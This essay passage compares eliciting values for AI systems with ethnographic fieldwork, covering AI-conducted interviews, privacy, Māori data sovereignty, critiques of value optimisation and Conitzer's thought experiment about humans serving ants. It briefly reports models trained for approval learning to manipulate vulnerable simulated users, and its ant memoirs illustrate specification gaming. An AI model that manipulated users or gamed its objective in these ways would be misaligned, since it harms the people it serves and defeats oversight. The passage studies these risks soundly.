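The more people explain about themselves, the easier they are to recognise. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), researchers told their AI interviewer not to collect confidential or identifying information. The instruction limits what the interviewer asks for, but people may volunteer such details anyway. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes a Claude-based interviewer that lets researchers use their own account with the AI provider and keep the data in the European Union. These options give control to the researchers rather than to the people they interview.

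Anthropic removed identifying details from its 80,508 interviews before staff analysed them. It had published all 1,250 transcripts from the earlier test with the participants' consent. In January 2026 the computer scientist Tianshi Li reported linking six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular published works, using ordinary AI tools with web search. A journalist also found the villagers of "Ballybran" despite their pseudonyms. A developer studying what scientists think of AI may not need to publish a description of each scientist's project.

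Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can control its own data. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, collected some 300 hours of recordings in about ten days, and used them to build speech recognition for the language. It kept the recordings instead of selling them to technology companies, and wrote a licence that lets others use its data only in ways that benefit Māori. People had good reason to contribute because they knew the organisation and would be able to use the result.

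Te Hiku Media's licence can't protect Māori speech that is already online. OpenAI trained its speech recognition system, Whisper, on internet audio that included Māori. A community can therefore control a collection it makes itself far more easily than what a company learns about it. Te Hiku Media was recording a language, and a group that recorded its norms in the same way would also have to decide whose version to include.

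### Are values there to be collected?

All these methods assume that a good enough procedure can record people's values. Schmer-Galunder argues that values arise from what people do together and keep changing as they do it, so nobody can simply extract them from behaviour. She disputes three assumptions behind current practice: that developers can infer values from behaviour and turn them into numbers, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is a good thing to maximise.

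She counters the first assumption with the bets Geertz described at Balinese cockfights. Men would stake large sums at even odds on a clearly outmatched bird to show whose side they were on. A program that assumed they wanted money would infer that they were bad gamblers. She also draws on the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss's work on gifts. People feel obliged to reciprocate a gift, but doing so at once turns the exchange into a payment. An AI assistant that inferred how much its owner valued returning favours, and returned each one for him within the hour, would soon offend his neighbours.

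She argues against the second assumption with the example of German foresters, who in the eighteenth century began planting trees in straight rows and clearing everything else to get as much timber as possible. Timber production rose, but generations later the soil was poor and the trees fell easily to storms and disease, because the foresters had removed the plants and animals that kept the forest healthy. Against the third, she points out that more of a good thing isn't always better. Being courageous doesn't mean taking as many risks as possible, and someone who picks friends for their usefulness doesn't really have friends.

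A deployed system still has to act on some set of values. When a mother asks a chatbot about her son's homework, any answer will favour some values over others. If the developer refuses to write those values down, the model will rely on whatever it absorbed from its training, which is harder to inspect or challenge. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar point about telling a model just to be "good" and leaving it to work out the rest. Ethnographers summarise too. Malinowski's books leave out most of what Trobrianders did, but they still help readers understand Trobriand life.

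But a summary can be too short to help. *Desired behaviors* (Schwerzmann and Campolo, 2025) quotes a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as their criteria partly because the words were "simple and memorable". Edelman and colleagues imagine a student asking an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could be "helpful" by giving the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas without the answers. A record that included situations and reasons, as the moral graph does, would give the system more information for choosing among these responses.

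The reply succeeds against the view that developers should not summarise values at all. It is less successful against Schmer-Galunder's third point, because consulting a summary differs from maximising a score based on it. A guest who has read that Balinese bets are about loyalty will probably behave better, but a guest who tried to display as much loyalty as possible would be very irritating. Developers can't avoid this problem entirely, since they train models by raising scores of some kind, but they can limit it by checking the results with people and changing the score when it becomes misleading.

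Schmer-Galunder accepts that optimisation works well in areas such as logistics. But it isn't always easy to tell where logistics ends. Scheduling hospital shifts, for example, is no longer just logistics when a nurse needs a day off for a funeral. Schmer-Galunder says she is offering "not a roadmap but a reorientation", and her paper includes no guidance for developers on such cases.

### Where an AI system is unlike a fieldworker

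An ethnographer usually goes home, while a deployed AI system stays in use. This lets developers keep checking what the system has learned, but the longer it stays in use, the more it may change the norms it is supposed to follow. It is also harder to remove. The Irish villagers could make Scheper-Hughes leave, whereas a person who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it but can't stop her employer or neighbours from using it to write to her.

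Malinowski spent years studying the customs of a few islands, while a single model, whose default answers lean towards Western views, may talk to people from hundreds of societies in an hour. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, which connects a general model to smaller ones that each represent a particular community or point of view. This might help a system recognise that a custom differs from place to place. But somebody has to decide which communities get a model and which model should answer a given user. Even people in the same household can disagree, as in Xia Xizhou, where children said they would hit back and their mothers would punish them for it.

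Ethnographers have careers and funders to think about, but a company can also sell access to its AI observer and retrain it. Anthropic used its own product to interview customers about AI and sort their answers, and it planned to use the results to improve the product. Outsiders have good reason to want to check those results, though the company's interest in them doesn't make them false. When Anthropic surveyed Americans, only 15% said they would trust AI companies with decisions about the technology's development and use. A developer who finds that a model has the wrong idea about Samoa can retrain it and correct the mistake for every user at once, which wasn't possible with an anthropologist like Derek Freeman. Retraining could also introduce a new mistake just as quickly.

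Finally, understanding a group is different from caring about it. The Human Terrain teams' interviews could have helped a commander settle a feud or exploit it. When Williams, Carroll and their colleagues trained models to win approval, the models learned which simulated users were vulnerable and manipulated them. Fieldworkers aren't always kind either, but most live among the people they study long enough to make friends and feel ashamed of letting them down. Codes of fieldwork ethics depend heavily on such feelings because there are few other ways to enforce the codes.

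Schmer-Galunder argues that when a chatbot tells a teenager "I love you", it copies the words of love but there is no one there who feels it. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever care about anyone. Either way, a test of how well a model predicts norms gives little evidence of whether it will respect them. Developers have to test that separately, by putting the model in situations where it could gain something by breaking a norm it knows.

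### Humans who serve ants

Fieldworkers and the people they study share most of their basic concepts. Malinowski had to learn what the kula was, but he already knew about gifts, boats and envy. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what would happen if an AI system were so much more intelligent than people that it had options they could not even imagine. He can't give an example of such an option, since he is human himself. So Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He assumes that the humans obey, and asks what instructions the ants should have given. Seven short memoirs by ant-serving humans describe what happens:

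| What the humans do | Result |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and spear anteaters, and learn nothing else | A disease destroys colonies and the humans have no idea why |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters so that they can kill more of them |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
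| Only give the ants information | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Take only actions that ants could recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not make a fungicide |
| Do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that can never leave Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council argues about what that is |

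The council in the last memoir works much as an ethnographer does. It watches the ants, communicates with them as far as it can, and interprets the results. Although not everyone on the council agreed, it concluded that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could see other colonies develop faster.

More fieldwork might not help, because an ant that understood relativity would be so unlike any real ant that its wishes might be poor evidence of what real ants want. The ants may have no wish about space travel for the council to discover, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's villager wants something, even if nobody can work out what by watching him. Conitzer adds that if the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for ants.

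Conitzer considers several replies. He doubts that AI will always stay close enough to people for them to follow its reasoning with enough effort and help, since physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He also considers whether there are moral facts that a superintelligent system could discover for itself, though people might not like what it found. He accepts that existing methods may be valuable for less extreme systems, which could still be very dangerous.

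The strongest reply is that people, unlike ants, have views about how they should be treated when they don't understand what is going on. A patient who can't follow an operation can still say what she hopes to be able to do afterwards, which risks she refuses to take, and who may decide for her if she is unconscious. An AI system could follow such instructions without knowing what she would want if she were as intelligent as it is. It could describe the likely results in terms she understands, prefer reversible steps, and avoid any option whose effects it can't explain.

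Conitzer allows that people might settle for limits like these, as long as they admit what they would be giving up. The humans who could lead infected ants away but not make a fungicide were following a similar rule, and many colonies died. Funai accepts the same kind of loss when it stays away from isolated peoples who might want a vaccine if they knew what one was. But a member of an isolated group can learn about vaccines and then say whether Funai was right to wait, whereas nobody will ever be able to make that judgment about an option permanently beyond human understanding. Under the rule, the AI system would still have to leave such an option alone, even though there may be no answer to what people would have wanted.
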